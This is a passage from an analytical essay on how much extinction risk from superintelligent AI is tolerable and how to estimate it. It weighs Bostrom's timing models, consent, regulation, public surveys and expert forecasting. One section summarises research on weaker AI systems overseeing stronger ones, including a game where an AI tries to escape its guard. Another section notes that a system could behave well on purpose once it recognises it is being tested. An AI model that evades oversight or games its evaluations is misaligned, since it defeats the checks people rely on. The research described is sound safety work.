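The risk a person should accept also depends on their circumstances. With the same coefficient and a tenfold gain for all, a person on half the average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 26%, while a person on twice the average should accept only about 6.5%. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from taking the risk, and Bostrom argues that the old and the sick do too, because they have less time to wait. But much of the AI industry is in rich countries, so the people with the most reason to accept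 the risk may be the least likely to share in the benefits.

### Building it later

The 97% comes from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting, as a patient might while the surgeon is still learning the operation. In this model, each year of delay makes AI safer, but one person in 40 dies that year and misses the benefits. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, and if it starts at 5%, launching immediately is best.

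His equations also give the risk that remains at the best moment to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400, and *r* is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. A system whose risk is already below *p* should launch at once.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk at the best moment to launch |
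|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

Allowing for delay therefore lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to 19%, or to 3.4% if safety work goes well. Both figures are still far above Russell's limit. The best launch risk would be one in 100 million only if safety work halved the risk every nine seconds.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. This plan assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it, so the pause would come too late if the main danger is escape during testing.

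He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. He is 58, so on Bostrom's argument he has more reason to hurry than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. They may disagree partly about probabilities, since under Bostrom's own model it is best to wait over a decade if the risk starts at 80% and falls by a tenth each year.

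Jones leaves delay out of his calculation, though he suggests it may be best to wait until the risk cannot be lowered any further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

### People who are not yet born

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic wrote that such a view "obviously shouldn't be the basis of societal decision-making". A defender replied that voters and governments use an even narrower basis, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone in future millennia. This is a fair description of politics but a weak defence, because neglecting foreigners isn't right just because governments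 do it. Another critic of the paper objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of their own years of life leaves out.

Longtermists, who think that future generations' interests should weigh heavily in decisions today, reach a very different answer. If humanity could survive for a billion years, a ten-year delay uses up one part in 100 million of its future. Waiting ten years would therefore be worthwhile to remove an extinction risk of one in 100 million, Russell's figure. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

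The main drawback of delay on this view is that something else might destroy humanity first. In Binder's (2021) *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If those other risks total one in 10,000 a year, waiting a century carries about a 1% chance of extinction, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9%. Waiting that long would never be optimal in Bostrom's model on those figures, because nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then.

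Jones found that concern for the future can also raise the acceptable risk. With a coefficient of 2 and unlimited consumption, giving future years more weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But when AI also halved death rates, the same change raised it from 30% to 91%, because longer lives would benefit every later generation and allow a larger population. This result again depends on the alternative being no AI at all. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk only from 50% to 47%. Someone who cares about the distant future would lose little by waiting for longer lives, so the 91% figure is not a good reason to hurry.

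### AI as protection against other dangers

Even a longtermist might accept some risk from AI if AI made other disasters less likely. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant considered a roughly one in 10,000 chance of extinction acceptable for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series. This person hoped AI might help prevent other catastrophes, and cited Toby Ord's estimates of their likelihood, including one in 30 for an engineered pandemic.

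Another participant called the figure "wild", because one in 10,000 of eight billion people is 800,000 expected deaths. Someone correctly replied that any comparison of extinction risks involves huge numbers of lives, so a huge number on one side doesn't decide it. If Ord's estimate is right, a model that made an engineered pandemic just 0.3% less likely than before would save as many lives in expectation as its own one-in-10,000 extinction risk would take.

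The economist's method leads to a similar conclusion. At $10 million each, 800,000 deaths cost $8 trillion, or $1,000 for every person alive. A model worth more than $1,000 to each person would pass the test.

But the person who proposed one in 10,000 also thought that AI progress would probably increase the other risks before it reduced them. In that case the argument counts against new models. It also fails if the other risks are tiny. A third participant put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. If that is right, an AI system that abolished nuclear war would take about 17 million years to offset a one-time extinction risk of one in 10,000.

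The same participant argued that 800,000 was too low because AI might also cause smaller disasters. The participant arrived at 68 million expected deaths by assuming that the sizes of these disasters follow the same pattern as deaths in wars. The point about smaller disasters is good, but the calculation is flawed because it implies that every new model is certain to kill at least 25 million people.

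*On extinction risk over time and AI* makes a more general objection to such gambles. It argues that if humanity accepts a risk of extinction whenever the benefits look good enough, it will keep finding good reasons to do so and will eventually go extinct. It allows exceptions when AI would lower the total risk of extinction and when the alternative is worse than extinction, such as permanent global tyranny.

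That is true if the risks keep coming at the same size. But a commenter on the essay points out that developers hope a safe superintelligence would end such gambles altogether. The commenter also thinks extinction from causes other than AI is very unlikely for decades, and so favours a coordinated pause of at least that long. If that is right, humanity may eventually want AI's protection but has time to make AI safe first.

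### Consent

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on a woman who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure that the operation would add centuries to her life. Building superintelligence would be like a single operation on eight billion patients, some of whom want it and some of whom do not. About two billion of them are children.

Nobody can get the consent of everyone they put at risk. Drivers, for example, endanger the pedestrians they pass without asking them. Most people accept this because the risk from each journey is small, they use the roads themselves, and an injured pedestrian can claim compensation. None of these reasons applies to a 5% risk of extinction, because the risk is large, some of the people exposed to it may get nothing from AI, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

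Some people might agree to the risk if they understood how much they stood to gain, as a developer might argue, but the risk worth accepting varies from person to person. With a coefficient of 2, a rule that allowed the 13% risk acceptable for the average American would expose someone with twice the average consumption to double the risk she ought to accept. The rule would be even harder to justify to someone who gained nothing.

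This suggests a better reason for very low limits than any comparison with reactors. If a risk is small enough, even people who get no benefit from it have little reason to object. The American safety goals for reactors use a similar idea. Above that level, developers need permission from someone entitled to speak for the people exposed.

Bostrom could reply that refusing to build superintelligence also imposes a risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and the sick have not consented to a delay. Many people see a moral difference between endangering someone and failing to rescue them, which is why a hospital may not risk the lives of 100 visitors to save one patient. Someone who sees no such difference will find the argument from consent much weaker.

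### Who should decide

AI companies are badly placed to give permission on everyone's behalf. Suppose the managers of a company give full weight to the lives of 1,000 people, including themselves and their families, and none to anyone else's. At $10 million a life, they would count a 5% risk of extinction as a $500 million loss and accept it for any larger profit. For the world, the same risk means 400 million expected deaths. Most managers are not that selfish, but a company that holds back may lose its place to a competitor whose managers are. Binder warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take even bigger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity.

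A regulator has no profits to protect and can hold every company to the same limit, and voters can replace the government that appoints it. It therefore seems better for regulators to choose the limit and for companies to show that they meet it.

Regulators have weaknesses too. The Department of Energy approved its own collider at Brookhaven, and a government that wants to beat a rival to superintelligence might judge its own projects just as generously. Officials can also be too cautious. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each successive group may see good reasons to wait a few more decades, and the delay may never end.

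No government can speak for everyone at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American limit would give no say to the other 96% of people who might die. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent everyone, but Bostrom fears that strict worldwide enforcement could turn a pause in AI development into a permanent ban or lead to a global police state.

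Governments have not settled on a number either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, on which computer scientists have no more authority than other members of the public. That is a good reason to consult the public before choosing a limit, as British officials did when they extended their scheme for tolerable risk beyond nuclear power.

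### What the public would tolerate

The most relevant survey is Australian. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers of 933 people to the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. His article paraphrases the questions. These are the findings that bear on a limit:

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI systems should be | 94% expect them to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
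| Delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Delaying it by 50 years | A majority in favour |
| Accepting a 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would refuse |
| Trusting technology companies to ensure that AI is safe | 23% do |

Noetel puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year. Allowing AI the same number of expected deaths would limit the probability of extinction to one in 53 million a year, about twice Russell's figure. The closeness of the two figures is probably a coincidence, and respondents who asked for the safety of an airliner may have been thinking of faulty chatbots rather than extinction. But it does mean that Russell's limit is not obviously stricter than what the public says it wants.

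When the survey question included benefits, people tolerated far more risk. Half of them did not rule out a 1% risk, which is about 500,000 times the aviation figure. Either the benefits changed their minds or they do not judge small probabilities consistently. A regulator who relied on the first question would set a very different limit from one who relied on the fourth.

The answers also conflict with Bostrom's model. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about living longer should accept a risk of up to 33% to gain another 20 years, yet half the respondents refused 1%. On his main assumptions, launching immediately at a 5% risk gives people 1,330 more years on average, while waiting ten years for a 0.5% risk gives them about 1,090, but four in five respondents preferred to wait. Most also supported a 50-year delay, which most of today's adults would not live through. They may have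 doubted that AI would bring such benefits, but many probably also cared about what happens after they die.

*Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, includes a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. The poll shows that people want developers to bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't show how strict they want the test to be, because the question named no probability. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that opinion on the subject is hard to measure, partly because AI is "a varied and shifting concept".

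People may also accept AI because they do not believe it is dangerous. The Australian polling company Roy Morgan (2025) surveyed 1,413 adults by text message in early October 2025, and one in four believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. Someone in the other three-quarters might use AI happily and still refuse a 1% risk of extinction if they thought it was real. The popularity of chatbots is therefore poor evidence that the public has accepted the risk.

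## Estimating the probability from expert judgement

A limit is useful only if a regulator can find out whether the actual probability is below it. Every estimate of extinction risk from AI depends on someone's judgement, though each method uses that judgement at a different point. Researchers have asked experts directly for a probability. They have also built estimates from smaller parts, such as the steps of a scenario, the fate of other species or the results of simulated games.

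### Asking experts directly

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events up to a year or two ahead. From June to October, participants made forecasts, explained and debated them, and revised them. The median expert (the middle one when answers are ranked) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

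The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Readers of the announcement pointed out that the experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who agree to spend months debating extinction, and who stay to the end, may take the risk more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

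In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI sceptics and people concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for an annual limit.

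A larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, also in 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a survey question that asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The question specified no time period, so nobody can convert the answers into an annual risk. It also counted disempowerment, which people could survive. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean was 50.5%. It was probably this high because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

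*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT study that made headlines in July, set its threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. They gave 18 of those risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes, and five of them more than 10% even with practical precautions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports that the highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, which it says could kill millions. But an outcome also counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion. A cyberattack that bankrupted several banks and killed nobody could qualify, so these figures cannot be compared with a limit on the probability of extinction.

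Researchers have also asked AI systems the AI Impacts question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. These answers provide little independent check on the human estimates, because the models learned from human writing that includes those estimates.

### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than expertise does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey of AI researchers that used two versions of a question about nearly the same milestone. One was about when machines could do human work, and the other was about when labour would be fully automated. The median dates were more than 69 years apart.

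For extinction, the format of the answer seems to matter even more. One reader of the tournament's report noticed that in the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. People who see a percentage sign tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would matter. If the experts' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become one in 33,000.

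Psychologists have found that people can give very unlikely events either too little weight or too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* explains that people usually ignore such events, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. Respondents to a survey about extinction may therefore give it too much weight simply because they were asked.

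### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

An analyst can break a disaster into steps, ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers to get the probability of the whole disaster. The best-known example is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He used six steps and estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

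*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition, adapted Carlsmith's steps and put them to 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. They were to assume that someone does invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. These were their average answers:

| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
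| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

When asked directly for the probability of the whole event, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. The two figures are close, so the answers were consistent, though they could still be wrong.

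The estimate depends on judgement about which steps to include and how likely each one is. Someone who finds every step fairly likely might give each one 80%. The product is then 26% for six steps and 7% for twelve, so an analyst can lower the estimate just by describing the same story in more detail. Careful respondents would give smaller steps higher probabilities, but not all respondents are careful. A list of steps also describes only one route to disaster. The third step in the table excludes terrorists who order an AI system to kill people, so the total risk must be higher than the product.

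The essay's own estimate is much lower, at about 1.6%. It argues that people are unsure how likely each step is, and that a single unlikely step makes the whole disaster unlikely. Suppose there are three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. If all three are 90%, the risk is 73%. But half the time at least two are 10%, and then the risk is below 1%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

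This is correct, but it does not make the risk tolerable. The average risk in the example is still 12.5%, and that is the chance of disaster for someone who has to decide without knowing which world they live in. Similarly, if one of ten identical bottles is poisoned, any given bottle is probably harmless, but a person should still not drink from one.

### Fault trees and simulation

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees for reactors, and some analysts have started to draw them for loss of control over AI. They list the threats, such as an AI system that hides its aims, and the safeguards that would have to fail for each threat to succeed. Since they are unsure of the inputs, they give each one a range of values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total risk, and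 repeats this thousands of times.

For AI, the ranges come from experts' opinions, because nobody has records of how often an off-switch fails against a system that tries to disable it. The simulation can make these opinions look more precise than they are. Suppose there are six routes to disaster, and each is equally likely to carry a risk of 1% or 3%. If the computer picks each value independently, high and low values mostly cancel out, and the total is between 8% and 16% in 97% of runs. But experts who are too optimistic about one route are probably too optimistic about the others. If the six risks are either all low or all high, the total is either 6% or 18%.

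As with any reactor-style analysis of AI, nobody can tell whether the list of threats is nearly complete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no agreement on what counts as good practice. The European Union's code of practice for developers of advanced AI nevertheless calls for "state of the art" methods, without defining the term.

### Reference classes

Research on forecasting suggests that the best place to start is usually a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen would probably predict how long it will take more accurately by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took than by thinking through every stage.

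In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applied the method to AI. One of his reference classes is the arrival of a much more intelligent species, which drove between 0% and 67% of other species to extinction, depending on the measure, with a weighted average of about 7%. Another is dangers that people have claimed could end humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons, which give an average probability of about one in 20,000 over 50 years. He found that the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 could be from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes.

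The choice of class is the main judgement, but there are others within each class. Freitas-Groff also considered earlier inventions that seemed threatening, none of which has killed everyone. A standard formula for estimating a rate from *n* cases without a single disaster is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

This gives 0.6% with 80 threatening inventions and 6% with seven. The count depends on whether someone includes dynamite, and whether they treat nuclear weapons as one invention or several. The 0.5 is an assumption about how likely disaster was before anyone looked at the record.

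Reference classes can also produce very low estimates. In an online discussion, one participant put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a risk of one in 100,000 per decade. The participant lowered this a hundredfold because humans live all over the world and face little danger from the competitors and climate changes that usually kill off mammals. To accept a much higher figure, the participant would need strong evidence, such as an AI catastrophe that killed a million people in a year.

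The next table converts the estimates that have a date into an average annual risk. The events differ slightly, since Carlsmith's estimate includes outcomes that some people survive and the participant's estimate covers extinction from every cause.

| Estimate | As stated | Average per year | Compared with Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff, highest | 1 in 6 by 2070 | about 1 in 270 | 360,000 times higher |
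| Carlsmith, first version | 5% by 2070 | about 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 times higher |
| Tournament experts | 3% by 2100 | about 1 in 2,600 | 39,000 times higher |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | about 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 times higher |
| Freitas-Groff, lowest | 1 in 10,000 by 2070 | about 1 in 500,000 | 200 times higher |
| Participant in the online discussion | 1 in 10 million in ten years | 1 in 100 million | The same |

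The superforecasters count as sceptics in this debate, but their median estimate is still about 5,000 times Russell's limit. Only the last estimate meets the limit, and it does so with no margin.

### The chance that oversight fails

Tegmark's research group at MIT has tried to use measurements instead of opinion. Many developers hope to control very capable AI systems by having weaker, trusted systems watch them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often the weaker system succeeds in four games. In one, an AI system has to find flaws that another has hidden in a computer program. In another, one system plays an AI trying to escape from a company and the other plays its guard.

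They rated the players as chess federations do, with Elo scores. If the guard's score in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a guard 400 points behind its opponent wins one time in 11. The researchers then took each system's general ability from a public ranking of chatbots and worked out how scores in each game rise with it. This let them estimate what would happen when the guard is much less capable than its opponent.

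They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. All the stages have to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. If each of three stages works 90% of the time, all three work 73% of the time.

With a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of stages, oversight succeeded in 9.4% of cases in the escape game and 51.7% in a debating game. The second figure is only slightly above the 50% a debate judge would get by guessing. Oversight therefore failed between 48% and 91% of the time. The upper end is close to the 90% Tegmark gave *The Guardian*.

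These are failure rates in games, and it takes judgement to treat them as the probability of losing control of a real system. The researchers told the AI player to try to escape, whereas a real system might not try. A third AI system made up the story and decided who had won. Describing an escape is also much easier than carrying one out. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and suggest using their method to estimate the Compton constant only after testing it in more realistic settings. Even then, the estimate would depend heavily on the size of the gap, which someone would have to choose.

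Their paper also shows how a risk adds up if people have to pass the same test repeatedly. If each new generation of AI has a probability *p* of escaping control for good, and a new generation arrives every *τ* years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

*τ* × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

With a new generation every year and a 10% risk of extinction each time, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about six and a half years. At Russell's limit, it would take 69 million years.

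### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of extinction, but the same people also answered questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had been settled by 2025. Four of them concerned AI's progress on difficult tests:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
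|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction is too low, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it will not kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate individuals were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

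The settled questions give little reason to trust anyone's small probabilities. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did much better than a typical individual, so it makes sense to ask many people. But a median cannot correct an error that most forecasters share, and most of them shared one about AI.

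More questions will be settled in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave a 9% chance.

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore all such estimates. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a government should not restrict people based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing an AI model burdens its developers and users, who can fairly ask for the evidence behind it.

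A probability could be good evidence if it came from past cases, as a car insurer's estimates do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past to have a suitable reference class. Freitas-Groff discusses a similar complaint, called "reference-class tennis" by critics, that people on each side pick the class that suits them. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low figure. For example, people who compare AI with the arrival of humans among other animals should worry more. This is a good use of reference classes, but a range from one in 10,000 to one in six supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reference classes can't settle the number.

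A probability could also come from a well-tested theory, the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. People who fear AI have a theory that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Even if the theory is true, it gives no figure for how often training will produce such a system or how often people will catch it in time.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider little better than a feeling expressed as a number. We trust weather forecasters' judgement because they make predictions every day and we can compare them with how often it rains. We have no such record for extinction. Even for less severe outcomes, testing a small probability takes many cases. If forecasters say that each new technology has a 1% chance of causing some disaster, about 300 technologies would have to pass without one before we could be 95% confident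 that they were exaggerating. For a probability of one in 100 million, it would take about 300 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about extinction are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Forecasters also lose very little by exaggerating a small risk. Under a common scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, a forecaster who says 1% instead of one in a million is penalised by only 0.0001 when nothing happens. The public's answers in odds and percentages support this suspicion. The tournament's results on AI progress weaken it somewhat, because forecasters underestimated that progress.

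The best reply is that a government that allows development to continue is also relying on a belief that reasonable people can reject, namely that the risk is low enough. If the estimates are too unreliable to justify a ban, they are also too unreliable to show that a developer meets a limit of one in 100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that in a free society the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others, whereas Russell thinks it falls on whoever endangers everyone. Better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

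### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties with a technical argument that its system is safe, instead of a survey. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even an excellent argument can rarely establish a very small probability. When a report says that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, it really means that the chance is one in a billion if the report is right. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

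P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula is the risk that remains because the argument may be flawed.

Suppose a developer argues that the chance of its system causing extinction next year is one in a trillion. A regulator checks the argument and thinks there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the regulator puts the risk of extinction at one in 100. The total risk is then at least

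1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is 1,000 times Russell's limit. Improving the developer's figure from one in a trillion to zero would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To meet the limit, the regulator would have to put the chance of a serious flaw in the argument below one in a million.

Hardly any argument deserves that much confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate must be higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill a patient. Errors also build up in long arguments. If each of 30 steps has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong,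 the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

The flaw may be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. Calculation errors are the most common. The paper by Tegmark's group, for instance, gives Compton's limit as three in 100,000, ten times the published figure. A model can leave out something important. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Theories fail less often, but more completely. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity helped keep it warm.

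If the report's estimate is one in a trillion, nearly any mistake that matters will mean that the true risk is higher, because it can be only slightly lower. With an estimate of 50%, by contrast, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

Another objection is that the formula implies that even dropping a pencil needs a safety review, since nobody can be certain that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel out. An AI developer cannot use the same reply, because many researchers have described how an advanced AI system might kill people, and few think that leaving it unbuilt is equally dangerous.

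The formula's weakest input is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. The regulator in the example put this at one in 100, which is itself a subjective probability. The participant who gave humanity a one in ten million chance of extinction over the next decade might use a similar figure, and the developer would pass easily. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its makers can prove otherwise might use 90%. A technical argument therefore still requires expert judgement, although it can make the final answer less sensitive to that judgement.

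The most effective way to reduce the risk is to add a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk when both fail is still one in 100, the remaining risk is one in 100 million. But it is hard to find two independent arguments about an AI system. One argument might be that the system is too weak to escape, and the other that it has no desire to. If the evidence for both is how it behaved in tests, a system that recognised the tests and behaved well on purpose would invalidate both.

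## Whether an expert estimate can decide compliance

Expert estimates of extinction risk can be good enough to justify precautions without being good enough to determine whether a developer has complied with a risk limit. They are more like a passenger's guess that the car is doing 90 than a reading from a radar gun. The guess is a good reason to ask the driver to slow down, but a court would want the radar reading before it took away the driver's licence.

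### What a compliance test needs

A weights and measures inspector who tests a petrol pump checks whether it delivers a litre, give or take 1%, when the display shows one litre. A second inspector would get nearly the same answer. If the first inspector's measuring can is faulty, someone will eventually find out by comparing it with a standard one. The garage owner cannot change the result by choosing the inspector or arguing with her, and a magistrate who upholds a fine can explain why.

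Estimates of extinction risk can meet the first requirement, that the question be definite. A regulator can specify the event, the period and the conditions, such as which precautions the developer takes and what its rivals are doing. This helps because people who seem to disagree are often answering different questions. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), a guide to using experts in earthquake studies, reports that misreading the problem was a major cause of apparent disagreement in earlier trials of risk assessment.

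Getting similar answers from different assessors is much harder. After months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', so the compliance result would depend on which group a regulator hired.

Nobody can correct an estimate of extinction after the event, either. Weather forecasters have a reason to be honest because someone can score them later. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *p* and announces *q*. Under a common scoring rule, her penalty is (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it stays dry, so she expects a penalty of

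*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by announcing what she believes. If the event is extinction, nobody will be left to impose the first penalty. Her expected penalty is then only

(1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* is zero. An expert who believes the risk is 10%, and who cares only about her score, should therefore say that there is no risk at all. Fines, lawsuits and damaged reputations have the same flaw. They can punish an expert for a false alarm but not for false reassurance.

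Humanity's survival provides evidence about the annual risk of extinction, but very slowly. Suppose one expert puts that risk at 1%, another puts it at one in 100 million, and a regulator initially trusts them equally. Each year without extinction makes the first expert about 1% less credible relative to the second, so her relative credibility would take 69 years to fall by half.

The estimates are also easy to manipulate, because an expert who privately believes 1% can say 0.1% and nobody can show that she lied. A verdict based on them might still survive in court. A judge would normally ask whether the regulator had followed its own procedure and given reasons that fit the evidence, rather than estimate the risk herself. The regulator would find its verdict much harder to defend if a second panel, chosen the same way, reached the opposite one.

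### Ten experts and one limit

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of one in 1,000 and asks ten experts for the probability that a new system will cause extinction in the next year. Their answers are one in 100 million, one in ten million, one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000 (twice), one in 1,000, 1%, 5% and 20%. Published estimates vary just as much. The lowest so far averages one in 100 million a year, while Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years is equivalent to about 33% a year.

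The regulator has to combine the ten answers into one. The developer passes if the regulator uses the median, which is one in 10,000, or the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together), which is about 8 in 100,000. But the developer fails if the regulator uses the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, which is about 2.6%, or 26 times the limit. Three-quarters of that average comes from the one expert who said 20%.

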